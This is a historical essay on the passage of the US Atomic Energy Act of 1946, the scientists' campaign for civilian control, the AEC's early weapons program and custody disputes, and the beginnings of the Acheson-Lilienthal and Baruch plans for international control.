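The scientists first campaigned against the War Department's atomic energy bill, the May-Johnson bill, which never became law. Ten months after May introduced it, Truman instead signed the Atomic Energy Act, which put atomic energy under five full-time civilians. The scientists had asked for something like this, but their campaign was not the only cause. Some senators and officials had their own reasons to oppose the May-Johnson bill, and the Senate had stalled it before most scientists had read it. The Act also kept much of the secrecy that the scientists had hoped to end.

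### The House hearings of October 1945

May gave the bill one day of public hearings, October 9. Szilard, the chemist Harold Urey and the physicist Edward Condon called this a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion," according to the National WWII Museum. Szilard and others went to Washington to meet a caucus of representatives, and the scientists asked the public to help them get more hearings. Helen Gahagan Douglas, a Democrat from California, sided with them and argued that Americans "must know more before their representatives act."

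May gave in to the protests and held a second day of hearings on October 18, when Szilard and Herbert Anderson testified against the bill. Time's *The Guilty Men* reported that his committee, "flooded with scientists' protests," had begun to overhaul it. The protests won some amendments, but most of the committee still wanted the bill and sent the revised version to the House, though some members filed minority views with the report (House Military Affairs Committee). The full House never voted on the bill, although the museum writes that it "sailed through the House."

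### Opposition in the Senate and the White House

The Senate had taken an interest in atomic energy well before this. In early September, while the scientists were still silent at the War Department's request, the Republican senator Arthur Vandenberg moved to set up a joint committee of six senators and six representatives to investigate it. McMahon introduced his first bill at about the same time. It would have put atomic energy under federal control and banned private exploitation, according to the Evening Post's *Use of Atomic Energy* (1945).

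Vandenberg then held up the May-Johnson bill, so no Senate committee could start work on it. The War Department had therefore lost its chance to get the bill through both houses quickly before the Chicago scientists first read it, about a week after it was introduced.

Vandenberg's plan for a joint committee failed. McMahon persuaded the Senate to create a special committee instead and became its chairman, as Gosling recounts. This kept atomic energy away from the Senate Military Affairs Committee, where Edwin Johnson, the May-Johnson bill's Senate sponsor, was a senior member. Johnson still had a seat on the new committee, as did Vandenberg.

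Truman withdrew his support for the bill late in 1945. The museum attributes this to the testimony and the public outcry, which convinced him that the bill was at odds with expert opinion. John Snyder, director of the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion, had analyzed the bill for him and complained that it did too little for research on peaceful uses. Snyder wanted a law based on scientific expertise.

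Snyder's staff also disliked the bill's plan for a commission of nine part-time members whom the President could hardly remove. That would have been a problem for any White House, whatever the physicists thought. Two of the staff, James Newman and Byron Miller, went on to help draft McMahon's bill. The American Institute of Physics' *Byron S. Miller papers* describes Miller as a lawyer and public official, and the collection includes drafts of legislation. Atomic Insights' *How did an oil shale investor hamstring his atomic energy competition* counts him among the people most responsible for writing the law and getting it passed.

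### McMahon's committee and its bill

McMahon's committee opened its hearings on November 27, with Condon as its scientific adviser. Condon had left Los Alamos in 1943 after a few weeks because he objected to its security rules, and he had just protested against May's one-day hearing. The campaigners therefore had a sympathizer in an official post. Because he advised a committee of Congress, he did not need the War Department's trust to keep his influence.

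The committee spent much of November and December learning nuclear physics. On December 10 it heard Szilard, whose testimony Leviero covered for the *New York Times* in *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*. Szilard told the senators that dispersing American industry and population against atomic attack would take ten years and cost $20 billion a year, while the Soviet Union could do the same in two or three years. He also said that secrecy had delayed the bomb by eighteen months. When Senator Johnson asked about the delay, Szilard's best guess was that the bomb could have been ready by about the spring of 1944.

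This was a clever argument because speed was the Army's own standard, but it was less fair to the Army than it sounded. Szilard's main example was that Americans should have realized in the autumn of 1940 that they could separate enough light uranium for a bomb, but didn't because scientists could not compare results. Bush's committee, not the Army, set the security rules in 1940. Szilard had a better example in the rules that stopped Americans from discussing plutonium production with their Canadian colleagues, who then developed a more efficient process by themselves. McMahon advised an Army captain who was taking notes to get the transcript to Groves, in case the general wanted to reply.

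On the same day, a public conference in Denver warned against any law that would let the government censor basic science or "direct the conduct of scientific research." Arthur Compton took part, although in October he had asked his staff to leave the legislation to the Scientific Panel. The conference opposed some of the same provisions his staff had opposed.

McMahon introduced his new bill on December 20. It provided for five full-time commissioners and the free circulation of basic science, and it contained no exemption that would let serving officers join the commission. None of this appears in the *Evening Post*'s description of his September bill, though that item is only a few lines long and may have left something out. Still, McMahon seems to have been interested in federal ownership first, and to have become interested in civilian control and open research during the autumn, as he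 listened to scientists and worked with Snyder's staff.

### The spy scare and the rewriting of Section 10

Hearings on the new bill began in January. In his *Letter to Senator McMahon* (1946), which the White House released on February 2, Truman praised the committee for giving people "a clearer insight" into the problem and asked for a law "with utmost speed."

Two weeks later, on February 16, the public learned that Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected and exposed a spy ring in Canada. The authorities there arrested 22 people. McMahon called a closed session with Groves, Secretary of State Byrnes and J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). Groves told the senators that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, had given Soviet agents information about the Manhattan Project.

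The more conservative senators now toughened the bill. They changed the title of Section 10 from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information" and rewrote the section around a new legal category called restricted data. The category covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to generate power. Such data was secret unless the commission decided that publishing it would do no harm. Lawyers later called this data "born secret" because the secrecy applied to an idea from the moment somebody had it, even if that person had never seen a government document.

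The Nunn May case was weak evidence for such a broad rule. Nunn May had worked on the Allied project and passed on its information despite full wartime secrecy. A ban on publishing would not have stopped him, though a closer investigation of his background might have. The Act's requirement that the FBI investigate everyone with access to restricted data addressed the problem more directly. The spy ring was also not the only cause of the change, since Groves had called the bill's security provisions weak from the start. News of the ring gave his side a vivid example when the committee was about to settle the wording.

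Douglas, who sponsored the McMahon bill in the House, still defended what remained of its provisions for sharing information. She argued that the American advantage in weapons could only be temporary, while a lead in research might last. The campaigners had made the same argument since October, but it persuaded fewer people after February.

### The Vandenberg amendment

In March the committee adopted an amendment by Vandenberg that created a board of officers to watch over the commission. The amendment's first version let the board review anything it thought relevant to "the common defense and security," a phrase that a suspicious officer could have applied to almost any laboratory in the country.

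Reporters asked Truman about the amendment on March 14. According to the transcript at the Truman Library (1946), he said the military should be consulted, but that it was "a mistake to believe that only the military can guard the national security." He doubted that the public, or even Congress, understood what civilian control meant.

The campaigners appealed to voters again, through an Emergency Conference for the Civilian Control of Atomic Energy. According to the museum, they had the support of groups as different as the Farm Bureau, the General Federation of Women's Clubs and the Congress of Industrial Organizations. Within weeks Vandenberg agreed to a narrower text, which limited the board to matters it thought related to "military applications." The concession was real but modest, because the officers on the board would still decide for themselves what counted as a military application.

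This episode is better evidence of the scientists' influence than the defeat of the May-Johnson bill, because they made a specific demand and the change followed quickly. Even in this case, however, the President wanted the same thing and had said so publicly two days after the committee's vote.

The committee debated its bill for more than five months. Time reported that the "last hot wrangle" was over whether the commissioners should be civilians. McMahon submitted the committee's report on April 19, and on June 1 the Senate passed the bill by voice vote without dissent.

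### The House vote and the conference

The bill now had to go through May's committee, which held hearings from June 11 to 26. The House passed it on July 20 by 265 to 79, with amendments that put a military representative on the commission. The large majority is therefore weak evidence of support for an all-civilian commission, because the amended bill did not provide for one.

A conference committee had to reconcile the House and Senate versions of the bill. According to Time, the senators, led by Vandenberg, insisted on an all-civilian commission, and the House backed down. Four months earlier, scientists had been attacking Vandenberg, saying he would bring the military back in. Once he had secured a liaison committee for the services, he was apparently content to keep them off the commission.

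The conference also had to settle a dispute over patents, in which the scientists played a much less prominent part. The Senate bill abolished private patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or weapons, and many representatives saw this as an attack on private property. Newman and Miller, in *Patents and Atomic Energy*, thought no other conflict over the Act was "so clearly defined and so bitter." Senator Eugene Millikin of Colorado spent ninety minutes arguing to the conference that only the Senate's version could preserve secrecy and serve the public in a field that taxpayers had paid for. The conference kept that version, both houses accepted the compromise bill on July 26, and Truman signed it on August 1.

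### What the Act contained

| | May-Johnson bill, October 1945 | First McMahon bill, December 1945 | Act of August 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioners | Nine, part-time, with indefinite terms; the President has little power to remove them | Five, full-time | Five, full-time, with staggered five-year terms after the first two years; the President can remove them for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance |
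| Officers' eligibility | Can serve as administrator and deputy | No exemption for serving officers on the commission | An officer must direct the Division of Military Application; no exemption for other posts |
| Military liaison | Advisory board on military applications | No liaison committee | Liaison committee from the War and Navy Departments, with a route of appeal to the President |
| Custody of weapons | Commission holds materials and plants; Groves wanted the military to hold finished bombs | Commission | Commission, until the President orders it to deliver weapons to the armed forces |
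| Secrecy | Commission writes its own security rules | Basic science free; "maximum liberality" with related technical information | Restricted data secret unless the commission releases it |
| Penalties for disclosure | Up to five or ten years in prison (accounts differ) | Without the heavy penalties that Congress added in 1946 | Up to ten years, twenty years, life or death, depending on intent |

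The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 excludes serving officers from the commission indirectly, without stating that commissioners must be civilians. Older laws restricted officers from taking civil posts, and Congress waived those laws only for the director of the Division of Military Application. It made no exception for the general manager, a post that replaced the powerful administrator in the May-Johnson bill. The President would appoint the general manager with the Senate's consent, and he would have only the functions that the commission gave him.

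The services also had influence through the Military Liaison Committee, which the commission had to consult on the development, manufacture, use and storage of bombs, and on the control of information about them. If the committee objected to something the commission did or failed to do, it could take the matter to the Secretaries of War and the Navy, and either Secretary could take it to the President. The officers could force a civilian to decide each dispute, though they had no power to overrule the commission themselves.

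Some scientists thought they had lost. In July the Harvard physicist Wendell Furry told The Harvard Crimson that the final bill gave only "the appearance of civilian control." He complained that the commission had to give all its information to the military liaison committee, while the committee did not have to open its own files. He was wrong about the committee, at least under the text that became law, which requires it to tell the commission about all of the armed services' work on atomic energy. But he was correct that the President could authorize the armed forces to make atomic weapons themselves. He also thought much would depend on whom the President appointed.

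Several provisions of the Act addressed scientists' complaints about the May-Johnson bill, including its lack of outside review. People could challenge the commission's actions in court, and the commission had to report to Congress every January and July. It also had to keep a joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives "fully and currently informed." This committee resembled the one Vandenberg had proposed in September 1945, so he may deserve as much credit for it as the scientists do.

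The Act also gave Conant the protection for small laboratories that he had requested in July 1945. The government would own every plant for producing fissionable material, except research facilities too small to produce enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. The commission had to distribute enough material for "widespread independent research." Any future treaty or international agreement would override the Act where they conflicted, which largely met the scientists' worry about international control, though only if an agreement was ever reached.

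The scientists did much worse on secrecy. The Act continued the Manhattan Project's "comprehensive, rigid controls" on information, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*. Section 10 said the commission should encourage the exchange of ideas, but subject to the common defense and security. It also barred any exchange with other countries about industrial uses until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. This ban applied to Britain, though Roosevelt had promised it continued cooperation after the war. The senators had not seen the wartime agreements, and McMahon told Churchill in 1952 that "there would have been no McMahon Act" if they had.

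The Act's penalties were harsher than the May-Johnson bill's, but they applied to narrower conduct. A court could impose death or life imprisonment for disclosing restricted data only if the offender had intended to injure the United States and the jury recommended the sentence. Otherwise, the maximum was twenty years for someone who meant to harm the country or help a foreign one, and ten years for someone who only had reason to believe the information would be used that way. The Attorney General had to approve every prosecution.

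A physicist who broke a security regulation without that intent or reason to believe committed no crime under Section 10. The Act punished breaches only of regulations on ore reports, research records and inspections, and health and safety. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* lists the "heavy-handed punishments" among the late changes that thwarted the scientists. The phrase fairly describes the sentences offenders faced, but a researcher who broke a rule through carelessness had more to fear from the earlier bill.

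### Weighing the causes

McMahon's ambition explains why there was a rival bill at all. He was a first-term senator who had introduced an atomic energy bill in September, and the special committee gave him a national platform. EBSCO's *Atomic Energy Commission Is Established* calls him "the prime mover" in shaping the law. But he could have built a reputation on many different atomic energy bills, and his September bill was apparently quite different from the one he introduced in December.

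The influence of Snyder's staff can explain part of the difference. A White House lawyer would have wanted full-time commissioners and a less independent administrator even without the scientists' campaign. The promise of open research is harder to explain without the scientists, since it did not strengthen the President's authority and Groves opposed it.

Rivalry between committees explains the bill's delay better than the scientists' protest does. The delay gave the scientists time to organize. They founded the Federation on October 31, four weeks after the bill arrived in Congress, and an undisputed bill with the President's backing might have passed by then. The scientists needed Vandenberg's hold on the bill, though he had not imposed it to help them.

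Americans' old distrust of standing armies made "civilian control" an effective slogan. It helped a few thousand scientists win over farmers, trade unionists and women's clubs who had no stake in physicists' freedom to do research. But the armed forces had enormous prestige after winning a world war, and in July 1946 the House voted to put an officer on the commission. Distrust of the military was evidently not enough by itself to secure civilian control.

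The scientists seem to have succeeded mainly where somebody in high office agreed with them. They got a civilian commission, which Truman also wanted and Vandenberg came to insist on. They had fewer powerful allies on secrecy, and by the summer they had lost most of what they had gained in December. The comparison is imperfect because the spy scare damaged the case for openness much more than the case for civilian control. Without the Gouzenko affair, they might have kept more of the original Section 10.

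The War Department's May-Johnson bill would probably have been delayed even without the scientists' protest, but the protest probably did affect what came next. Without it, Congress might well have trimmed the commission's powers, added some provision for presidential control and passed the bill.

### Three histories and the missing evidence

The main histories differ in emphasis. Miller (1948) wrote *A Law Is Passed* as a participant. He is almost certainly the "legal scholar" whom the National WWII Museum quotes as calling the scientists "a major political factor in the formulation of atomic energy legislation." He argues that Congress had no precedents or party positions on atomic energy, which gave energetic newcomers who understood the subject an unusual opening. Miller worked on the same side as the scientists and was likely to think well of them, but he had also done much of the drafting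 himself, which gave him a reason to credit the lawyers more.

*The New World, 1939-1946* (Hewlett and Anderson, 1962) is the official history, sponsored by the Atomic Energy Commission's own historical committee. It treats the rise of the scientists' opposition as part of the story of autumn 1945, alongside McMahon's committee and its quarrel with the Army. Its chapter on 1946 is organized around the President, the Senate and the House. This arrangement gives the impression that the scientists helped start a fight that politicians finished. An official history that follows a bill through government will tend to give that impression, because officials leave more memoranda than petitioners do.

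Smith (1965), in *A peril and a hope*, writes about the scientists' movement and treats the law as one episode in a campaign whose larger aim was to prevent an arms race. According to Boston Review's *Alice Kimball Smith*, she had been on the staff of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and she knew many of the people she wrote about. A book like hers risks giving the movement too much credit, the reverse of the risk in the official history. When Congress does what a movement demands, the demand can look like the cause even if Congress was already going that way. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* cites both books for the scientists' part in defeating the May-Johnson bill, so the disagreement is about how much the scientists mattered later.

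To show that the bill would have failed without the scientists, a historian would need evidence that people with the power to stop it had decided to do so for reasons unrelated to the scientists' campaign. A memorandum from before October 9 in which Snyder's office advised Truman to drop the bill because it weakened the presidency would be very good evidence. So would letters in which Vandenberg told colleagues that he would never accept the bill, or a count of senators from the first week of October showing a majority against it. Vandenberg's hold shows only that he wanted Congress to study the subject first, and he might have accepted an amended bill after that study.

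The known evidence about Truman points the other way. Snyder's analysis appealed to scientific expertise. That would have been an odd ground for rejecting the bill if Truman had heard from no scientists except Bush, Conant and the Scientific Panel, since nearly all of them had publicly endorsed it.

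## What civilian control changed in practice

The campaigners' phrase "civilian control" could mean that civilians ran the laboratories, that civilians held the bombs, that a civilian decided whether to use them, or that research served peace more than war. The Atomic Energy Act put civilians in charge of the laboratories and, for a few years, of the bombs. Truman had claimed the authority to decide on their use before the Act, and peaceful research ranked behind weapons from the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) second month.

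### Civilians in the laboratories

Truman chose David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electric power agency, as the AEC's first chairman. The Senate nearly refused to confirm him. Opponents thought him soft on communism, and Robert Taft of Ohio seemed open to giving atomic energy back to the Army. *Atomic Shield*, the AEC's official history (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), reports that in a straw vote the night before the decision, a slight majority wanted to send the nomination back to committee. The Federation of American Scientists sent senators many letters and telegrams, Vandenberg spoke for Lilienthal, and on April 3, 1947, the motion to send the nomination back failed by 52 votes to 38.

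Less changed below the five commissioners. The Army had hired universities and companies to run its laboratories, and the AEC continued to do so. Brookhaven, a new laboratory on Long Island for the universities of the Northeast, had negotiated its contract with the Army in 1946. The AEC's acting director of security, Thomas Jones, had been Groves's security officer at Los Alamos.

The AEC was also slow to pay for basic science. Its director of research had only $10 million for the fiscal year 1948. That spring Louis Ridenour, a dean at the University of Illinois who had campaigned for the McMahon bill, accused Lilienthal in a letter of being afraid to offend conservatives in Congress and the armed forces. If Groves had done the same, he wrote, "I should long ago have attacked him publicly." Hewlett and Duncan quote the letter in the *Research* chapter of their history. The Navy was helping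 a dozen universities build particle accelerators and had asked the AEC to share the cost. But by 1952 the AEC was supporting hundreds of nuclear scientists in their own laboratories.

### How restricted data worked

The Act defined restricted data by subject, regardless of who produced the information or where. Unlike ordinary government secrets, restricted data does not need an official to classify it. A chemist with no clearance or government contract, working from library books, would possess restricted data if they found a better way to separate uranium-235.

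The rule was this broad because a bomb design is equally useful to a foreign government whether it comes from Los Alamos or from a private citizen. But officials can hardly keep an idea secret if they have never heard of it, and they usually learn of one when its author is about to publish. In 1979 the government used the Act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb by a writer without a clearance. A judge blocked the article for six months, until others published similar material and the government dropped the case.

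Inside the program, the rule operated through security clearances. A February 1947 regulation required the FBI to investigate every AEC employee before hiring, even for jobs that didn't involve restricted data, and every contractor's employee who would have access to such data. Jones expected each investigation to take four weeks, but the backlog soon lengthened the wait to six weeks or more.

The AEC gave even cleared advisers some facts only orally. When its General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists chaired by Oppenheimer, asked how many bombs the country had, the members closed their notebooks and a commissioner recited figures that were accurate only to within 20 percent. Hewlett and Duncan saw all the evidence on weapon requirements but could not publish the numbers in 1972. The campaigners had wanted voters to judge atomic policy, but for decades the public could not learn the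 size of the arsenal.

### Weapons first

Several officers attended the General Advisory Committee's meeting on February 2, 1947, but the scientists decided which priorities to recommend to the AEC. Oppenheimer wanted to give reactors at least the same priority as weapons, because electric power might persuade the public that atomic energy had a peaceful future. Fermi shared that hope but thought the international situation was too dangerous for that. He asked for more plutonium, a test of existing weapons and work on a hydrogen bomb. Nearly everyone agreed with Fermi, and Oppenheimer reluctantly gave way.

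Two months later Truman learned how few bombs he had. There were about 13, none of them assembled, according to the Defense Department's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978). The AEC restarted an idle reactor at Hanford and built two more. In the spring of 1948 it tested new designs at Eniwetok, a Pacific atoll, in the Sandstone series. The first test released energy equal to 37,000 tons of TNT, compared with about 20,000 for the Nagasaki bomb. The new designs also made mass production possible. By January 1949 the civilian AEC could make more bombs than the Joint Chiefs of Staff had asked for in 1947.

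Wainstein, in *Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning*, a declassified study, gives the number of nuclear weapons that each side held:

| Year | AEC | Armed services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| 1948 | 56 | 0 | 56 |
| 1949 | 169 | 0 | 169 |
| 1950 | Just under 300 | 0 | Just under 300 |
| 1951 | 429 | 9 | 438 |
| 1952 | 823 | 9 | 832 |
| 1953 | 1,152 | 9 | 1,161 |
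| 1956 | 2,262 | 1,358 | 3,620 |
| 1959 | 3,968 | 8,337 | 12,305 |

The arsenal grew about ninetyfold in six years of almost complete civilian custody. The share of the AEC's money that went into it is less certain. Kenneth Royall, who had helped draft the May-Johnson bill and was now Secretary of the Army, put the share at 98 percent in 1948, but he was arguing for military custody at the time and gave no breakdown. Any exact figure would also depend on how one counts plants whose product could fuel either a bomb or a reactor. Still, the AEC's general manager estimated in June 1949 that the services' latest request would need at least $230 million of new construction, compared with the $15 million allotted to the research director in that year's budget request.

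### How the military set its requirements

The Military Liaison Committee told the AEC how many bombs the services needed. Until 1949 it based its figures mainly on how many the AEC could produce, so the requirement never exceeded the supply by much. After the Sandstone tests, the committee asked for a substantial increase. Its chairman, William Webster, was a civilian because James Forrestal, the first Secretary of Defense, had reorganized the committee under civilian leadership. In the spring of 1949, Webster and General Kenneth Nichols, Groves's former deputy, toured the plants to find out their maximum output and the cost of expanding them. On May 26 Webster sent the AEC the new requirements.

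Lilienthal thought Webster was ordering atomic bombs as if they were rifles. He did not see how he could recommend the increase to the President without knowing the war plans behind it, which the services would not show him. In July Truman ordered a review by the Secretaries of State and Defense and the AEC chairman, all with full access to the facts. Hewlett and Duncan say that Lilienthal counted this as a victory for civilian control. But the draft report, written before Truman announced the first Soviet atomic test that September, recommended the increase, and Lilienthal complained that he had still seen no evidence to justify it. Civilian control had forced the services to explain their request to other officials, but it had not reduced the number of bombs they wanted.

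### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress might have checked both the AEC and the services, but members outside the Joint Committee had little basis for disputing what it told them. The Act entitled the committee's eighteen members to information that the AEC could not give their colleagues, and all atomic energy bills went to the committee.

Brien McMahon became chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1949. He hired William Borden, a young lawyer who had seen a German V-2 rocket fly past his bomber during the war and had written a book urging instant atomic retaliation against any sneak attack. Both men believed that the country could never have enough atomic bombs, and they questioned the AEC closely about delays and unused capacity at Hanford. On July 14 McMahon complained to Louis Johnson, Forrestal's successor as defense secretary, that the military had been asking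 only for what the AEC could make, not what the country would need in a war.

McMahon, the senator most closely identified with civilian control, was thus urging the Pentagon to ask for more weapons. His reasons were consistent with the law he had sponsored, which determined who would run the program but did not limit its size. He also suggested publishing the number of bombs to deter the Soviet Union. Publication would have given voters the fact they most lacked, but the number stayed secret.

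### The dispute over custody

The War Department asked to hold some of the bombs in December 1946, before the AEC had opened. The AEC postponed an answer, and Truman's transfer order gave the AEC the whole stockpile. Groves moved to the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, which trained military teams to assemble bombs. He proposed that the AEC and the Secretary of Defense ask the President to give all the weapons to the services. In November 1947 General Brereton, who chaired the liaison committee, told Lilienthal that readiness required "actual custody of the completed weapons."

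The request became urgent in early 1948, when Communists seized power in Czechoslovakia and Soviet forces began to obstruct traffic to Berlin. In May the liaison committee and four of the five commissioners met in New Mexico to hear both sides. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, argued that inspecting stored bombs was part of learning how to improve them. The Sandstone tests had made almost every component in the stockpile obsolete, so the laboratory would need the weapons back in any case. The next day Nichols, who had succeeded Groves, argued that a single command must control everything it needs in battle, and that men could not rely on a weapon they had never handled or repaired.

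Bradbury's argument was sound in 1948, but most of the General Advisory Committee recognized that it could not last. They expected military teams to learn the work eventually. Lilienthal relied more on the political argument that the bomb had diplomatic consequences unlike those of any other weapon and that the law had given the President a special responsibility for it.

On June 24, 1948, Soviet forces cut the last land route to West Berlin. On July 21 the two sides had fifteen minutes with Truman. Donald Carpenter, chairman of the liaison committee, read a long memorandum aloud while the President squirmed in his chair. Lilienthal handed over his own paper and talked about policy. Truman said that the bomb was not a military weapon, because it "is used to wipe out women and children and unarmed people." Lilienthal's notes, *Meeting with the President* (1948), record Royall's protest that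 spending so much on weapons made no sense "if we aren't going to use them." Lilienthal thought this could not have reassured Truman about trusting the military. Lilienthal was not neutral, but a record from the other side, *Meeting at the White House* (1948), also shows Truman insisting that he would keep responsibility for using the bomb.

Truman refused the request two days later. His formal letter cited public policy, the connection between custody and research, the efficiency of the existing system and the state of the world. Forrestal wrote in his diary that Truman gave the coming election as the reason and said they could reconsider afterwards. The election can't have been the whole reason, because Truman was still refusing in April 1949. The services also hurt their own case by quarreling over which of them would deliver the bomb. The budget director, James Webb, told Lilienthal that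 giving the bomb to "these competing, jealous, insubordinate Services" was a terrible prospect.

The services gained physical possession of the weapons in stages. By 1950 they were doing most of the work at the storage sites. One site had 11 AEC employees and about 500 military personnel, who guarded, inspected and repaired the weapons. The nuclear core of each bomb was a separate capsule, so Truman could release the rest of the weapon without it. After the Korean War began in June 1950, he let the services store bombs without cores overseas. Eighty-nine were in Britain by the end of July, and others went to Guam and to aircraft carriers. The AEC kept the cores in the United States, ready to be flown to the bombs.

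On April 6, 1951, Truman ordered the transfer of nine complete bombs, which the Air Force took to Guam. Gordon Dean, Lilienthal's successor, learned of the request and telephoned the White House, but Truman had already decided. Wainstein reports that Dean had told the liaison committee in March that AEC custody was an empty concept, because the military already did so much of the work.

In September 1952 Truman approved rules that gave the Defense Department custody of weapons overseas and of as many at home as readiness required. The military had only nine complete bombs when he left office in January 1953. That June President Eisenhower approved sending nuclear cores to Guam and to aircraft carriers, and larger transfers followed. The Defense Department still objected to the system for releasing the weapons the AEC kept. The AEC estimated that an order from the President could reach a storage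 site in twelve minutes, and the department replied that this assumed ideal conditions. By 1959 the services held about two-thirds of the stockpile.

### Who could order an attack

Truman had reserved the decision on further atomic attacks for himself while the Army still held every bomb. On August 10, 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves reported that another bomb could be ready in about a week. Marshall replied that no one was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President." *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, from The President and the Bomb, treats this as a better starting point for presidential control than Hiroshima, where Truman had mostly let existing plans go ahead.

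*US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* points out that the Act dealt with custody of the bombs but not with who could order their use. In May 1948 Royall still had to ask whether the Joint Chiefs could order an atomic attack on their own initiative. The National Security Council, the President's advisory body on defense and foreign policy, answered in September that only the President could. Until then, AEC custody had partly made up for the lack of a written rule, because the services had to get the bombs from the AEC before they could use them.

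### Whether the Act made the difference

Defenders of the Act can point to those years. During the first Berlin crisis, when there was no written rule on using atomic bombs, civilians held every complete American bomb, and the services had to ask an unwilling President for them. Defenders can also cite university research and laboratories such as Brookhaven as evidence that the Act helped open science, but this evidence is weaker, because the Navy was paying for university accelerators before the AEC would, and the Army helped start Brookhaven.

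A harsher reading, that civilians ran the arms program officers would have run, is right about the arsenal. The AEC's scientific advisers put weapons first, its plants outpaced the Joint Chiefs' early requests, and McMahon wanted still more. When Truman announced his decision on custody in July 1948, he said that recent advances in atomic weapons vindicated the public's faith in civilian control, though many campaigners had hoped for a different kind of success. But for several years the bombs stayed with the people who built them, who could not use them, rather than with the people trained to do so.

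The arsenal would probably have been about as large under the May-Johnson bill. Ore, reactors and bomb designs limited production until 1949, and the Soviet test and the Korean War would have put any commission under pressure to expand. The effect on science is much harder to guess, because it would have depended on the security rules written by the bill's commission, which was never created.

The Army held the whole stockpile from August 1945 until the end of 1946, and the services held most of it by 1958. No one used a bomb without the President's authority in either period, though Eisenhower gave some commanders advance approval for certain emergencies. This suggests that the President could control the bomb's use even when the military held it. But the country was at peace and had very few bombs in the first period, and it had written rules by the second. Neither period was much like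 July 1948, when Berlin was under blockade and the government was still two months from adopting its rule on use. Under the May-Johnson bill, a serving officer could have been running the storage sites by then, and the services might never have needed to ask Truman for the bombs.

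## Why neither strategy secured international control

Advisers and campaigners had quarreled over the domestic law, but both cared more about international control, which would put the dangerous parts of atomic energy in every country under an international body. They had a real chance to achieve it in 1946, when Oppenheimer, an adviser, wrote most of the American plan and the campaigners supported it. But the United Nations talks had failed by the end of the year.

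### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

In December 1945 the Soviet Union agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the United States needed a policy to take there. Byrnes set up a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, with Bush, Conant, Groves and the lawyer John McCloy as members. The committee gave the work to five consultants, although Groves objected. Lilienthal chaired the group, and the other members were Oppenheimer and executives from Monsanto, General Electric and the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company.

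Oppenheimer taught his colleagues the physics and did most of the drafting. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) says the others knew little or nothing about atomic energy. That understates the knowledge of Charles Thomas of Monsanto, whom the Scientific Panel had consulted on its wartime study. But the group followed Oppenheimer's lead, and after seven weeks all five agreed on a plan.

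Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues started with the usual idea of outlawing the bomb and sending inspectors to enforce the ban. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) explains why they gave it up. The same material could be used in a power station or a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge what a plant's owner meant to do with it. One plant for separating uranium-235 might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Inspectors could not recognize a factory that worked on a principle unknown to them, and few able scientists would want such dreary work. Each government would also suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat first.

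The consultants proposed changing what counted as a violation. An Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium and run every dangerous operation. Because only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium, anyone else's mine would be a warning sign, whatever its purpose. The Authority would also do research, so that its staff knew at least as much as anyone trying to evade them.

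The consultants considered an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: finding the raw material, producing enough fissionable material of the right quality, or turning that material into a weapon.

| Dangerous, for the Authority alone | Safe, for nations and private bodies, with light controls where needed |
|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Using radioactive tracers in science, medicine and industry |
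| Enriching uranium-235 | Running small research reactors on denatured fuel |
| Running reactors that make plutonium and plants that extract it | Running power reactors on denatured fuel |
| Research on atomic explosives | Other research |

Denatured fuel contains an added isotope that makes it unsuitable for a bomb and that chemical methods cannot remove. The consultants thought a country that seized the fuel from one power reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons from it. Making the fuel would also generate power in the Authority's plants, about as much as the safe reactors generated, so the Authority would have produced about half of the world's atomic power.

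Groves and some scientists attacked the reliance on denaturing soon after the report came out. Denaturing can work for uranium. Most power reactors today run on uranium with only a few percent of uranium-235, and nobody can make a bomb from that without enriching it further. It does not work for plutonium, because a bomb can use plutonium from a power reactor. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore go too far when they call the technique impossible. The consultants had admitted that the denaturant could be removed and that new discoveries might change what was safe and what was dangerous, but they still based the private half of their scheme on denaturing.

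Barnard and colleagues also planned for the Authority's collapse. It would spread its plants and stockpiles among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its own soil, its rivals would have plants of their own. The group pointed out that until the plants were spread out this way, other nations' only protection against American bombs was to trust American intentions or run a secret project of their own.

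The plan was much vaguer about the transition to international control. The United States could keep making bombs after the Authority began operating, and would disclose its knowledge in stages, ending with the design of the bomb. The consultants left the timetable to the diplomats, though they recognized that other countries' acceptance of the plan might depend on it. Acheson's committee, which included Groves, endorsed the report as a starting point. In their covering letter, the members estimated that the first disclosures might shorten a capable country's five-year bomb program by up to a year.

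### Baruch's terms and the Soviet reply

On March 17, 1946, the day the committee sent the report to Byrnes, Truman asked the financier Bernard Baruch to represent the United States in the talks. He chose Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch was 75 and refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's plan.

Baruch kept the Authority but added penalties. The consultants had deliberately left these out, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, because they did not want to suggest that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. On June 14 Baruch told the United Nations commission that there must be "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators (Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* reproduces the speech). Under his plan, no country could use its Security Council veto to block the punishment.

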